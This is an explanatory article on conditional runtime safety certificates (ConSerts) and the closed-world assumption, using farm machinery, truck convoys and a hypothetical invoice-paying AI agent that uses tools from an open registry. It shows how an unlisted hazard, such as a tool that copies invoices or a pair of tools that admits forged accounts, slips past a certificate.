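# The closed-world assumption in runtime safety certificates, and whether it survives open agent registries

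## What is a runtime safety certificate, and what is the closed-world assumption?

A runtime safety certificate is a safety approval that engineers prepare before a system goes into use and that the system evaluates automatically while it operates. It suits machines that must work with partners their makers have never seen, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers, or cars that settle the right of way among themselves at a crossroads. To write one, engineers list in advance the kinds of partner the machine may meet and the ways the combination could cause harm. The closed-world assumption, a term from database theory, is the rule of treating whatever is missing from a list as absent or false. It matters for certificates because no list of partners and dangers is certain to be complete.

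### How a system gets its approval

Most safety-critical industries use similar definitions, and those in ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road vehicles, are typical. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Since engineers can rarely assess harm directly, they look for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A hazard usually hurts someone only in a particular situation and mode of operation. For example, if a baler can drive the tractor in front of it, one hazard is that the pair will start moving by itself from a standstill. This may do no damage in the middle of an empty field, but it could kill someone near a children's playground.

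Early in development, engineers carry out a hazard analysis. They list the hazards, work out the situations in which each becomes dangerous, and rate the risk. For each serious hazard they set a safety goal (here, that the machine must not accelerate by itself from a standstill) and an integrity level, which determines how rigorously developers must build and test the function. They then search for causes, often with fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They add countermeasures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe, backed by evidence from this work.

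*Runtime Certification* (2008), by John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes certification as a judgement that using a given system in a given context carries no unacceptable risk. In the older practice, developers follow a prescribed process and submit prescribed test results, and the argument that connects those results to safety stays largely implicit. The safety case, which spread from Britain after several disasters in the petrochemical industry, makes that argument explicit so that an assessor can examine it. Under either practice, certification comes at the end of development, when the assessor expects to see the finished product.

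Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, traced that expectation to the reasonable principle that people can certify only what they completely know and understand. Under the standards, developers must therefore determine every possible interaction of hardware and software, and consider every mode of operation of their own system and of every system that works with it. If they later change the system, they must analyse the impact and verify the changed parts again, or sometimes the whole system. According to Trapp, the general standard IEC 61508 even prohibits a system from moving its software to other hardware when a component fails. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, explained that the current standards don't match newer machines because most systems were closed and had little automation when committees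 developed them.

### The tractor and the baler

Farm machinery shows the limits of this process. A round baler rolls rows of cut hay or straw into bales. Under a scheme called Tractor Implement Management, the baler can control the tractor that pulls it. It sets the speed, steers along the row, and stops the tractor when the bale reaches a preset size so that it can eject the bale. A common communication standard lets the two machines exchange these commands even if their makers have never spoken to each other.

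Each maker has a safety case for its own machine, but nobody has analysed the tractor and baler together. Two good safety cases do not show that the combination is safe, since many problems first appear when engineers join the parts, as Trapp pointed out. Even if the tractor responds correctly to every command and the baler sends only commands that suit the tractors its designers had in mind, the two may still lurch forward while someone stands between them. The farmer connects the machines in the yard, so there is also no final integrator, a company that assembles the whole system and is responsible for it.

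Manufacturers first dealt with this by analysing specific pairs together and enabling the automation only for those. The number of combinations to check is the product of the options for each component, so ten tractors, ten balers, five makes of operator terminal and five positioning systems give 2,500, and one new tractor adds 250 more. These illustrative figures are low because they leave out software versions and optional equipment, such as the scanner that measures the row of hay ahead of the tractor. Nobody could afford to check every combination by hand.

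### Moving part of the check to runtime

Rushby came to the problem from aircraft safety. Flight software certification had become good enough that accidents seldom happened under the conditions designers had anticipated, and Rushby judged that most of the remaining accidents came from violated assumptions. In August 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, went through a series of wild excursions because the unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The designers of the restart procedure had assumed that at most one would be faulty.

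Rushby proposed to write such assumptions into the safety case as the premises of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The formula means that the design S provably meets the requirement R as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Once engineers have written the assumptions in this form, they can generate small monitoring programs that check some of them during operation. This moves part of the certifier's work to runtime, which is why the approach has the deliberately provocative name "runtime certification". Another of Rushby's papers, *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, uses the milder phrase "just-in-time" certification.

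Rushby acknowledged limits to the proposal. Runtime checks were meant to supplement approval before use, not replace it, and they cannot cover every assumption. The 777 could not have just monitored its accelerometers for faults, because detecting a faulty component reliably is the hard part of fault tolerance. A monitor can also miss a failure if it checks the wrong property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The fuel computer in charge was giving the right commands but could no longer transmit them, and the backup stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. The requirements were faulty, so a monitor that compared the software with its requirements would have raised no alarm. Rushby therefore proposed taking the monitored properties from the safety argument for the whole aircraft.

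Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, extended the idea from single systems to systems that meet in the field. *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010) sketches the approach, and a doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), works it out. Their conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is the best-developed kind of runtime certificate. Safety experts examine the argument and issue the certificate before the product goes on sale, but they leave certain conditions open because the facts that would settle them do not exist yet. A ConSert links each safety property that a system promises (a guarantee) to the properties it needs from its partners (demands) and to checks it must make at runtime (runtime evidence). When machines connect, software combines their certificates and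 works out which guarantees hold for the combination, and therefore whether the machines may run together.

This lets the baler's maker analyse baling once, for any tractor that offers certain properties, while the tractor's maker certifies which properties the tractor offers. In the illustration above, thirty certificates replace 2,500 joint analyses, because the numbers of machines are added instead of multiplied. This reduction depends on a shared vocabulary, since the baler's maker can require a property of an unknown tractor only if the whole industry has agreed on what that property is called and what it means.

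### Reiter's closed world

Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases*, presented in 1977 and published in 1978, uses the example of an airline database that records flights and the cities they connect. Someone who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not. This isn't stated in the database, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the airline has listed every flight. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption and summarized it as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false".

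Under the open-world reading, the missing entry leaves open whether Flight 103 goes to Toulouse, so the answer is "unknown" until someone finds out. Ordinary logic works this way because it accepts only what follows from the stated facts.

In formal terms, let DB be the stored facts and rules. For every statement P that nobody can prove from DB, the closed-world assumption adds its negation, and the answers to a question are whatever follows from the enlarged set:

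DB ∪ { ¬P : DB ⊬ P }

The closed-world assumption saves considerable work because negative facts don't have to be recorded. Reiter gave an example with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. A program that reasons in an open world cannot name anyone who does not teach student B, although two of the teachers have no entry for B. To get the natural answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

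Reiter noted that the method presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the record keeper does not know whether a certain teacher has a certain student and leaves the entry out, the method concludes that the teacher does not have that student. Partial knowledge can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the database contains only the information that one of two flights goes to Toulouse, without specifying which. Neither flight can be proved to go there, so the rule concludes that neither does, which contradicts the database. Reiter showed that this cannot happen if the database is consistent and contains no such either-or statements. Closed-world conclusions are also provisional. A theorem in ordinary logic still holds when premises are added, but adding one row to the timetable can overturn the conclusion that there is no flight.

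Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications. It is reasonable for an airline timetable because the airline decides which flights exist and can therefore list them all. A safety case relies on a similar inference with weaker support. The engineers list the hazards, show that they have controlled each one, and conclude that the system is safe. That conclusion also requires that no other serious hazard exists, which testing against the listed hazards cannot establish. Engineers accept this premise because the analysis was thorough and they know what they have built. In *Safety in Open Systems*, a talk for industry, Schneider said that the designers of established methods and standards started from the assumption that systems and contexts are completely known, and that nobody can assume this any longer in open systems.

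### Degrees of openness

Trapp and Schneider distinguish three settings, which differ in how much anyone can know beforehand. In a closed system, a final integrator guarantees safety, and the system never changes beyond the configurations the integrator has assessed. The tractor and the baler are each closed systems on their own. Everything relevant to safety is available during development, so the maker of a closed system comes nearest to the airline's position.

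A tractor and baler coupled in the field form an open system in a closed ecosystem. The system is open because nobody knows during development which tractor will be coupled to which baler. But the types of machine are known, and they all follow the same rules. The industry also knows in the abstract how a tractor and an implement can work together, so its engineers can analyse that cooperation once and for all. ConSerts were designed for this kind of setting, where changes are foreseeable.

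Open ecosystems also lack common rules. Systems from different industries cooperate ad hoc, in ways nobody considered at design time. There is no generic safety concept because nobody can predict what kinds of system will interact, or how. Trapp and Schneider regarded such ecosystems as a distant prospect and restricted their method to closed ones as an intermediate step.

They also distinguished the two cases by timing. A farmer couples the machines while they stand still, so there is time to run the checks and even have the farmer confirm something by hand. Cars approaching a crossroads have to form a temporary group while moving, within a hard time limit and with no one to ask.

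### Agents, tools and registries

Software now has something close to an open ecosystem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the model that can send a payment, read a file or query a database. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the increasing deployment and capabilities of such agents among the past year's key developments in AI risk.

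Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the replacement, an open standard that lets any AI application use tools offered by separate programs called servers. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the application asks a server for its tools and receives a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs. A weather tool, for instance, takes a location and, optionally, a unit of temperature. The application combines the tools from all its servers into one collection, and the model chooses from it. MCP's tools specification allows the model to find and call tools automatically and allows a server's list to change over time, though it also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

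A registry is a directory where agents, or the applications that host them, find tools and other agents. The Model Context Protocol project (2025) opened a preview of its official registry in September 2025, describing it as an open catalogue of publicly available servers whose maintainers supply the information about them. Companies and marketplaces can build their own public or private directories on top of it.

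MCP gives agents and tools a common way to communicate, but it does not provide an agreed list of the kinds of tool that exist or the harm each kind can do in combination with others. Anyone may publish a new kind of tool at any time, and an agent may start using it in the middle of a task. The question is whether a safety approval based on a list drawn up in advance can still protect anyone under those conditions and, if not, what could replace the list.

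## What must designers write down in advance, and how is the certificate checked?

A ConSert consists of a few yes-or-no formulas. Each one links a guarantee, which is a safety property of the machine, to the conditions under which it holds. The formulas are simple enough for a small processor to evaluate, but every term in them comes from a hazard analysis or an industry standard that people must finish before the machines meet.

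### The formulas

For every guarantee g, engineers write a Boolean function of the demands and the runtime evidence, in which the output and all the inputs can only be true or false:

g = f(d₁, …, dₘ, r₁, …, rₙ)

An input d is true if a partner meets that demand, and an input r is true if that runtime check succeeds. The function combines them with AND gates, which need all their inputs to be true, and OR gates, which need only one.

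Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts for practitioners, gives an example in which a laser scanner monitors the floor around a factory robot that people work beside. The guarantee that the area far from the robot is clear of people has the form (F ∨ V) ∧ A. F means that the far zone is empty, V that any object the scanner has detected is approaching at no more than 2 metres per second, and A that a health and safety engineer has approved the installation.

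The program code that Fraunhofer IESE generates from such a certificate applies Reiter's closed-world rule by treating a reading that has not arrived as false. This is harmless with AND and OR gates, because changing an input from true to false can never change their output from false to true. A missing reading can therefore remove a guarantee but cannot create one. A NOT gate would break this property, because a missing reading could then make a guarantee true. Trapp used only AND and OR, but remarked that engineers could in principle add other Boolean functions.

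Ordinary modular certificates, which cover one component of a larger system, contain a single fixed set of guarantees and demands. That works when a central integrator tells the suppliers what to build. Trapp thought it very unlikely that one independent company's demands would match another's guarantees, so a ConSert offers several guarantees of different strength, each with its own function. It also has an invariant, a condition that must be true for any of these guarantees to hold, and a default guarantee, which has no conditions and permits only very limited operation.

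The software evaluates the invariant first. If it is true, the software tries the function for the best guarantee, then the one for the next best, and stops at the first that comes out true. If the invariant is false or every function fails, only the default guarantee remains. For guarantees numbered from best to worst, with invariant I, the rule is:

valid guarantee = the lowest i for which I ∧ fᵢ is true, otherwise the default

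### The baler's hazards

The maker of the round baler has to analyse baling as a whole, although it builds only one of the machines, because it supplies the automated application. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, assumed that makers of farm machinery had agreed by convention that whoever supplies this application is responsible for the combination of machines while it runs automatically. Without such a convention, each company could regard the combination as the other's responsibility.

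Their analysis names four hazards. While the machines are working, the pair might accelerate or steer by itself. While it is standing still, it might start to move, or the power take-off might start. (The power take-off is the rotating shaft through which a tractor drives the machine behind it.)

Engineers find hazards of this kind by taking each function that one machine offers the other and using a fixed set of guide words to ask how it could go wrong. EMC2's *WP6*, a poster from a European research project, shows two rows from such an analysis of baling. The function is the state of the tractor's auxiliary valves, which control the flow of hydraulic oil. Under the guide word "omission", no oil flows when it should, and the baler's rear gate stays shut when it must open. Under "commission", oil flows when it should not, and the gate opens at the wrong moment. Possible causes include a failed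 sensor, a failed control unit, and an unwarranted request from some third device on the network. The analysts did not need to know which device, because they had a row for unwanted requests from any source.

Designers next rate each hazard. The safety standard for farm machinery, ISO 25119, expresses the required rigour as an agricultural performance level (AgPL). Promwad's *ISO 25119 & Software Development for Functional Safety of Agricultural Machinery* lists five levels, from a (the lowest) to e. In *WAP*, Schneider and colleagues assigned level d to self-acceleration from a standstill near housing, because a bystander could not control the movement, it could be life-threatening, and people were assumed to be exposed for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time. In remote areas, the assumed exposure is only 0.1 to 1 per cent, so level c is enough.

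A traditional safety case would take the worst case and require level d everywhere, which would exclude tractors that are safe enough for a remote field. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, explained that runtime certificates avoid this loss of performance by looking for the worst case in the current situation instead of the worst case in all possible situations. The baler's certificate accordingly has three guarantees:

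1. With high integrity, the baler may use all its automatic functions anywhere.
2. With medium integrity, it may use them only in certain areas.
3. Under the default guarantee, it may not start the pair from a standstill or steer automatically.

To derive the demands from these guarantees, engineers write an ordinary safety case for the baler and look for places where the argument depends on something outside the baler. Fraunhofer IESE calls these places "intended breaking points". Each has the form "if another system provides a service with the following properties" and becomes a demand. Other parts of the argument may depend on facts that nobody can know before operation, such as where the machines are or whether a person has approved the set-up, and these become runtime evidence. The certificate uses an AND gate where the safety case requires all of several points to hold, and an OR gate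 where one of them is enough.

If a wrong speed reading from the tractor would be dangerous, the baler's maker can either design the baler to detect the error or require the tractor to prevent it. A baler that detects more errors can work with more tractors, but it costs more to develop.

### A shared vocabulary

The baler's maker has never seen the tractor, so it can state its demands only in terms that both companies already use. ISOBUS, the industry's communication standard, specifies the functions that a tractor and an implement can offer each other, and Trapp proposed it as the basis for a catalogue of service types. For each type, engineers work out how the service can fail. In Trapp's generic scheme, it can deliver a grossly or subtly wrong value, fail to act, act when it should not, or act too early or too late. Each failure defines a type of safety property, which a service has if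 its provider keeps that failure under control.

Most properties need a further parameter to be precise. Suppose a tractor accepts acceleration commands from an implement and requires them to have the correct value. If the parameter is 0.5 m/s², the property holds as long as each command is within 0.5 m/s² of the intended acceleration. The standard has to define which parameters each property takes. An integrity level expresses how much confidence the promise deserves.

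The software can compare a demand with a guarantee mechanically. Fraunhofer IESE requires the two to have the identical service type, so a service with a similar purpose but a different type name does not match. If the property is a number, the ranges must also fit. If the demand sets a maximum, such as a delay of at most 5 milliseconds, the range that the partner promises must lie inside the demanded range. If it sets a minimum, such as at least half a second of warning, the promised range must cover the demanded range.

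In *WAP*, the start of the baler's best guarantee looks like this:

`TIMBalingSwSc(1): AgPL = b, SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`

The first part names the service, automated baling with a swath scanner (the sensor for the row of hay), and ranks this guarantee first. The last part guarantees protection at level d against self-acceleration from a standstill. "AgPL = b" is shorthand for every safety property that the standard defines for this service, so it does not cover any way baling can fail that the standard leaves out.

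### Two tractors

A simplified certificate for the baler shows how its parts work together. The inputs follow the examples by Trapp and by Schneider and colleagues, but the two tractors and the levels for steering and power take-off are illustrative.

- D means that the tractor guarantees, at AgPL d, not to accelerate by itself from a standstill.
- C means the same at AgPL c. A tractor that offers d also meets a demand for c.
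- W means that the tractor guarantees correct steering and power take-off at AgPL c.
- E is runtime evidence that the safety function that prevents operation during standstill is working.
- R is runtime evidence from satellite positioning and an annotated map that the machines are in a remote area.

The first two guarantees then have these functions:

f₁ = D ∧ W ∧ E

f₂ = C ∧ W ∧ E ∧ R

The invariant I in Trapp's certificate requires that both machines currently comply with ISOBUS, that the baler has passed a self-check, and that a special protocol has confirmed that the two can work together functionally. Suppose a farm has tractor A, which offers level d for standing still, and an older tractor B, which offers only level c.

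| | A, near houses | B, remote field | B, near houses | A, near houses, after a fault in the standstill function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | true | true | true | true |
| D | true | false | false | true |
| C | true | true | true | true |
| W | true | true | true | true |
| E | true | true | true | false |
| R | false | true | false | false |
| f₁ | true | false | false | false |
| f₂ | false | true | false | false |
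| Result | guarantee 1 | guarantee 2 | default | default |

Tractor B is allowed to bale automatically in the remote field but not near houses, although neither machine has changed. Tractor A is allowed to work in both places until the standstill function fails. In the two cases that end with the default guarantee, the farmer can still use the machines but has to start and steer by hand.

The result for tractor B depends on a correct location check. If an outdated map shows an empty field where a playground now stands, R is true and the formula permits what the hazard analysis was meant to prevent. Trapp therefore required engineers to certify each piece of runtime evidence to the integrity level of the guarantee that depends on it. For the location check that would mean level c, a strict requirement for a map. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that the mechanism itself has to be safe,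 but assumed for their example that it can be made so.

The software evaluates the certificate when the farmer connects the machines and again whenever the combination changes. It can also monitor some of the evidence while the machines work. If a guarantee falls below what the current operation requires, the machines can stop safely or switch to a more limited mode. Fraunhofer IESE's code takes a majority vote over the most recent readings. With three readings, as in its speed test, a single false value has no effect, but a real change registers one reading late.

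### Evaluating a chain of systems

Many applications involve more than two machines, and a partner's guarantee may depend on a third system. The software therefore starts with the systems that depend on no others, which are the leaves of a tree. They check their own runtime evidence and pass the resulting guarantees to the systems that depend on them. Those systems then check whether their demands are met and pass on their own guarantees, until the evaluation reaches the application at the root. For the baler, the software evaluates the tractor and the swath scanner before the baling application.

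The factory robot has a longer chain, in which the guarantee at each level is a number of seconds. At the bottom, the laser scanner guarantees a minimum time between detecting a person and that person reaching the robot. Fraunhofer IESE assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the zone extends 0.8 metres beyond the minimum that the scanner needs for its own response time and measurement errors, the scanner can guarantee 0.5 seconds. The certificate for the workspace subtracts the network delay, say 0.05 seconds, and passes on 0.45 seconds. If the robot arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.4 seconds from reduced speed, this guarantee meets only the demand for reduced speed, so the whole application may run at reduced speed.

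Some problems in a chain of services can't be found by checking each link separately. Engineers often rely on two sensors so that one can fail safely, but this gives little protection if both depend on the same component. They can rule out a shared dependency during development if the system is closed, but for open systems, Trapp's certificates include a runtime check of independence. Each component stores a table of the services that each of its own services depends on. The check follows these tables down both chains and collects the names it finds. If a name appears in both, the services are dependent and the check fails.

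The second outcome relies on the same inference as the airline timetable. The software finds no shared entry and infers that there is no shared dependency, which is correct only if every maker has recorded every dependency. Two sensors that draw power from one unlisted battery would pass. The closed-world rule is cautious when it treats a missing sensor reading as false, because the machines then do less, but here a missing entry lets them do more.

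### What was fixed beforehand

Very little of this happens at runtime. Reich and colleagues reduced the runtime part to two activities, matching the guarantees and demands of different systems and monitoring runtime evidence. Everything else has to exist already:

| Item | In the baler example | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Service types | Speed, steering, power take-off, baling | Industry standard |
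| Types of safety property and their refinement rules | Self-acceleration, with a parameter for standstill | Industry standard |
| Hazards | Self-acceleration, self-steering, unexpected start of the power take-off | Manufacturer of the application; the certifier reviews the analysis |
| Guarantee levels | Full automation anywhere, full automation in certain areas, default | Manufacturer; the certifier approves each level |
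| Demands | No self-acceleration from a standstill at AgPL d | Manufacturer, in the terms of the standard; the certifier approves them |
| Runtime evidence | Location, working standstill function, independence of services | Manufacturer for checks within one machine, industry standard for checks across machines; the certifier approves both |
| System configurations | Baling with or without a swath scanner | Manufacturer; the certifier approves a ConSert for each |
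| Responsibility for the whole | Whoever supplies the automated application | Agreement within the industry |

The certifier may be a safety expert, an independent organization or an authorized body. It has more to examine than for an ordinary certificate, because it must check every variant that the machine might select later. This limits how many variants a manufacturer can offer in practice. Trapp noted that even when engineers can foresee all the possible configurations, there may be too many to cover in a certificate.

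Responsibility for setting integrity levels is divided. According to ISO (2018), ISO 25119 sets out general principles and does not identify performance levels for particular applications. The scope note from CSA Group, a standards organization, adds that standards for specific machines can set these levels. The baler example has no such standard, so the manufacturer sets the levels from its own hazard analysis. If two manufacturers rate the same hazard differently, the software can still compare their levels correctly, but it cannot determine which rating is right.

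The industry must also agree on the protocol by which machines exchange and evaluate their certificates. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* assigns the shared vocabulary to standardization organizations or similar institutions and the certificate to the manufacturer, who derives it from the safety case. The manufacturer then compiles the certificate into a program and installs it. After that, the inputs can change the certificate's result but not its structure. If an unusual tractor turns up, the baler cannot add a demand to its certificate, nor can it add an input for a danger that its designers overlooked.

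### Identity and type

The makers left the tractor's identity open, so the baler's certificate would work just as well with a tractor that comes onto the market ten years later. A demand is a universal statement that any partner offering this service with these properties at this level will do. The certifier can check that statement once, without a list of tractors, just as a proof about all triangles does not need a list of triangles.

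A proof about triangles needs a definition of a triangle. The certificate likewise depends on what x may be, which properties of x matter and what could go wrong with x. Designers must list all three before anyone writes the certificate.

The truck convoy that Reich and colleagues analysed shows how much can stay open within these limits. A person drives the front truck, and a control system keeps the second truck close behind it to save fuel. The engineers carried out the hazard analysis for two roles, leader and follower, without regard to which trucks would fill them. The hazard is that the gap becomes shorter than a safe distance, which they took from a model by the driving-technology company Mobileye and its parent Intel:

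d_safe = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + ρ·a)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes with at least b_F, and the leader brakes with at most b_L. The first three terms add up to the follower's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the leader's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

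None of the six values is known until the trucks are on the road. Suppose both travel at 80 kilometres per hour, the follower might accelerate at 1 m/s², and the braking rates are 5 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the leader. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the follower must stay about 22 metres behind. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, about 11 metres is enough. Reaction time depends partly on the quality of the wireless link, which gets worse in rain, so rain can double the safe gap. The certificate can handle this because its designers knew that reaction time matters and included it.

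The designers fixed the set of six quantities and the two roles. The formula describes two trucks, one behind the other, and has no term for a car that cuts in between them. Somebody would have to extend the analysis to cover that case, and no measurement of the six quantities, however precise, would show that it was missing.

For the same reason, the partner's type has to be on the list. If an implement maker invents a service for which the standard has no type, a tractor's certificate cannot contain a demand about it, because the demand would need a name that did not exist when the engineers wrote the certificate. The same is true of a new way for a familiar service to fail. A missing hazard is harder to notice, because nothing in the formulas shows that it is missing. If nobody had thought of the power take-off starting at a standstill, f₁ would have one condition fewer and be true more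 often.

Trapp described the cases that runtime certificates can handle as "known unknowns", facts that engineers can identify during development but cannot yet settle. If a system has to adapt to situations its designers did not anticipate, a certificate is not enough, because someone or something has to revise the safety argument behind it.

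## What happens when the system meets something that is not on the list?

A ConSert's formulas determine how the system responds to things its engineers did not foresee. It responds cautiously if something a formula requires is missing, and permissively if the hazard analysis omitted a danger. The cases below are deductions from the evaluation rule, not tests by Trapp or Schneider.

### An agent that pays invoices

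Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, converts foreign amounts into euros and sends the money. Its engineers have written a runtime certificate in the style of a ConSert, which covers three service types: document reading, exchange rates and bank transfers. They identified three hazards: the agent could pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong recipient, or pay an invoice twice. Under the best guarantee, the agent may pay without asking anyone. The formula is:

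f₁ = T ∧ X ∧ B ∧ P

- T means that the document-reading tool guarantees to return the amount and account number as printed.
- X means that the exchange-rate tool guarantees a rate within 0.5 per cent of the market rate.
- B means that the bank-transfer tool guarantees to send the stated amount to the stated account, and to refuse a second transfer for the same invoice.
- P is runtime evidence that the recipient's account is in the company's supplier register.

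Under the default guarantee, the agent may only prepare payments for a clerk to approve.

The engineers did not list the hazard of an outsider obtaining the invoices, which show what the company buys, from whom and at what price. They saw no connection between this hazard and exchange rates, because an exchange-rate service needs only two currencies and a date. One day the usual source of rates is down, so the agent searches a registry and finds a currency converter with accurate rates. For convenience, the converter also accepts whole invoices and reads the currency, amount and date from them. Its operator keeps a copy of every invoice.

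### A partner of an unlisted type

Suppose the operator has registered the converter under a separate type, "invoice conversion". Since a demand and a guarantee must have identical service types, the converter cannot meet the demand for exchange rates. X is false, so f₁ is false, and a clerk has to look up the rate and approve the payment. The certificate has protected the invoices from a danger that nobody foresaw, but it would also have excluded an honest converter registered in the same way.

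This protection works only if the agent needs the unlisted tool to meet a demand. If the usual source of rates is back, so all four terms are true, the agent might find a tool that checks invoices for tax errors. No formula refers to tools of that type, so f₁ stays true whether or not the agent uses it. Similarly, the baler's formulas mention the tractor, but a third machine that joins the network does not affect them unless it changes a listed reading.

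To close this gap, engineers would have to add a condition that no unlisted partner takes part. ConSerts could include such a condition, because Trapp's catalogue of runtime evidence includes checks that the combination has the expected structure. But the condition would exclude every new kind of tool, even harmless ones, which would remove much of the reason for searching an open registry.

### A listed type with an undeclared effect

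Suppose the operator has registered the same converter as an exchange-rate service. The type matches and the rate is accurate, so X and f₁ are both true. The agent pays invoices by itself and sends each foreign one to the converter. It pays each invoice once, in the right amount and to the right recipient, but a stranger collects the company's purchasing records through the converter.

The engineers had demanded an accurate rate, which is what the payment needs. A guarantee covers a particular property of a service and does not promise that the service does nothing else. An effect that no formula mentions therefore cannot change the result.

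The default guarantee may not help either. If the converter's rate moves outside the permitted range, X becomes false and the agent goes back to preparing payments for a clerk. It may still ask the converter for a rough figure for the draft, and the operator still gets a copy. The default guarantee has no conditions that could become false, so its safety depends entirely on the hazard analysis behind it.

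Physical systems can also affect each other in ways their interfaces do not describe. Rushby (2017), in *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, gave the example of a system that gives another so much computing work that the second overheats and could catch fire. A list of exchanged services would not mention heat. Inspecting the converter's code, if the operator published it, might expose the copying, but no general method always works. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that no finite set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

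### A hazard that arises only from a combination

Two devices can also be dangerous together even when neither has a hidden effect. Rushby described a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine that are each safe alone. The anaesthesia machine can supply enriched oxygen, in which the laser can start a fire.

If each device had a ConSert and its makers had not considered the other device, both would reach their best guarantee. Analysts use the usual guide words to look for deviations, such as a value that is too high or a command that comes too late. Here the laser emits the intended beam and the anaesthesia machine delivers the intended mixture, so an analyst who studied either device alone could find nothing wrong.

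The certificates of the laser and the anaesthesia machine would not be evaluated together either, because neither device uses the other's services. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that safety is a property of the whole system in its context, which the individual systems cannot observe. Their solution is to have one system organize the cooperation and take responsibility for the whole while it lasts. This works for baling, where the baler runs the application and its maker has analysed the tractor and baler together. In the operating room, hospital staff combine the laser and the anaesthesia machine by placing them at the same table, and no application is in charge of both.

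Once somebody knows about the hazard, it is fairly easy to manage. Rushby suggested disabling the laser while the machine delivers enriched oxygen, or telling the machine not to use enriched oxygen while the laser is on. In a ConSert, the laser's formula would then also require runtime evidence that there is no enriched oxygen nearby. Missing oxygen data, which previously made no difference to the laser, would now switch it off.

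The invoice agent could meet a similar problem. P stops most forged invoices, because a fraudster's account is not in the supplier register. Suppose the agent finds a tool that updates the register by copying in the bank details from new invoices. Both this tool and the transfer tool work exactly as described. But if the agent uses them together, the account number on a forged invoice can enter the register, which makes P true and releases the payment. The engineers had listed payment to the wrong recipient as a hazard, but had not listed this way for it to happen.

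Analysing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three tools form 3 pairs, while twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### A partner that changes after the check

Suppose the software evaluates the certificate on Monday, when the converter is harmless, and the operator starts keeping copies on Thursday. The agent continues to work under Monday's result. The software can monitor some evidence continuously, but Trapp expected it to repeat other checks, such as whether two services are independent, only when the application starts or the structure changes. The converter still has the same name and type, so nothing triggers a new evaluation.

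Other changes are easier to catch. If the converter's rates become inaccurate and the agent compares them with a second source, X becomes false and the agent stops paying by itself. If the operator issues a new certificate and announces it, the software can evaluate the combination again. Safety standards encourage tractor makers to do this by requiring a new analysis after a modification. The operator of an online tool has no comparable obligation and can change it at any moment without telling the companies that use it.

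More frequent checks catch some changes sooner. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day and evaluates the certificate once a day, a change at a random moment affects 100 invoices on average before the next evaluation. Evaluating the certificate before every call would reduce this to almost none, but only for changes to the formulas' inputs. Those inputs don't include whether invoices are being copied, so the agent wouldn't detect the copying even if it evaluated the certificate every second.

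Rushby recommended treating integration as an ongoing process, in which the safety argument may need periodic review as the systems and their surroundings change. Such a review could find the copying if it re-examined the list of hazards as well as the readings.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

The closed-world rule produces these different results because it applies to both favorable and unfavorable statements about a tool. The agent becomes more cautious if the software treats "This tool guarantees an accurate rate" as false until someone has confirmed it, but less cautious if the software treats "This tool leaks invoices" as false because nobody has recorded it.

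The same point can be made with the formulas. Let H be the set of hazards that really exist, L the set that the engineers have listed, and c_h the condition that keeps hazard h under control. Leaving aside OR gates, the certificate computes F, while safety requires S:

F = ⋀ c_h for all h in L

S = ⋀ c_h for all h in H

If L contains every hazard in H, then S is true whenever F is true. A missing reading can only turn F from true to false, so the only possible error is an unnecessary refusal. This assumes that the conditions and readings are correct.

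If hazard k exists but is not on the list, F has no term c_k. Leaving a term out of an AND gate has the same effect as setting it permanently to true, so F can be true while c_k is false, and the system can operate when it should not. Every overlooked hazard either enlarges the set of situations in which the system may operate or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a system faces three listed hazards and one unlisted one, and the safety condition for each holds in 90 per cent of encounters, independently of the others. The certificate permits operation in about 73 per cent of encounters, but only about 66 per cent are safe, so one permission in ten is wrong. If the engineers list ten more hazards with the same odds, the certificate permits operation in only about 25 per cent of encounters. One permission in ten is still wrong, because none of the new checks concerns the unlisted hazard.

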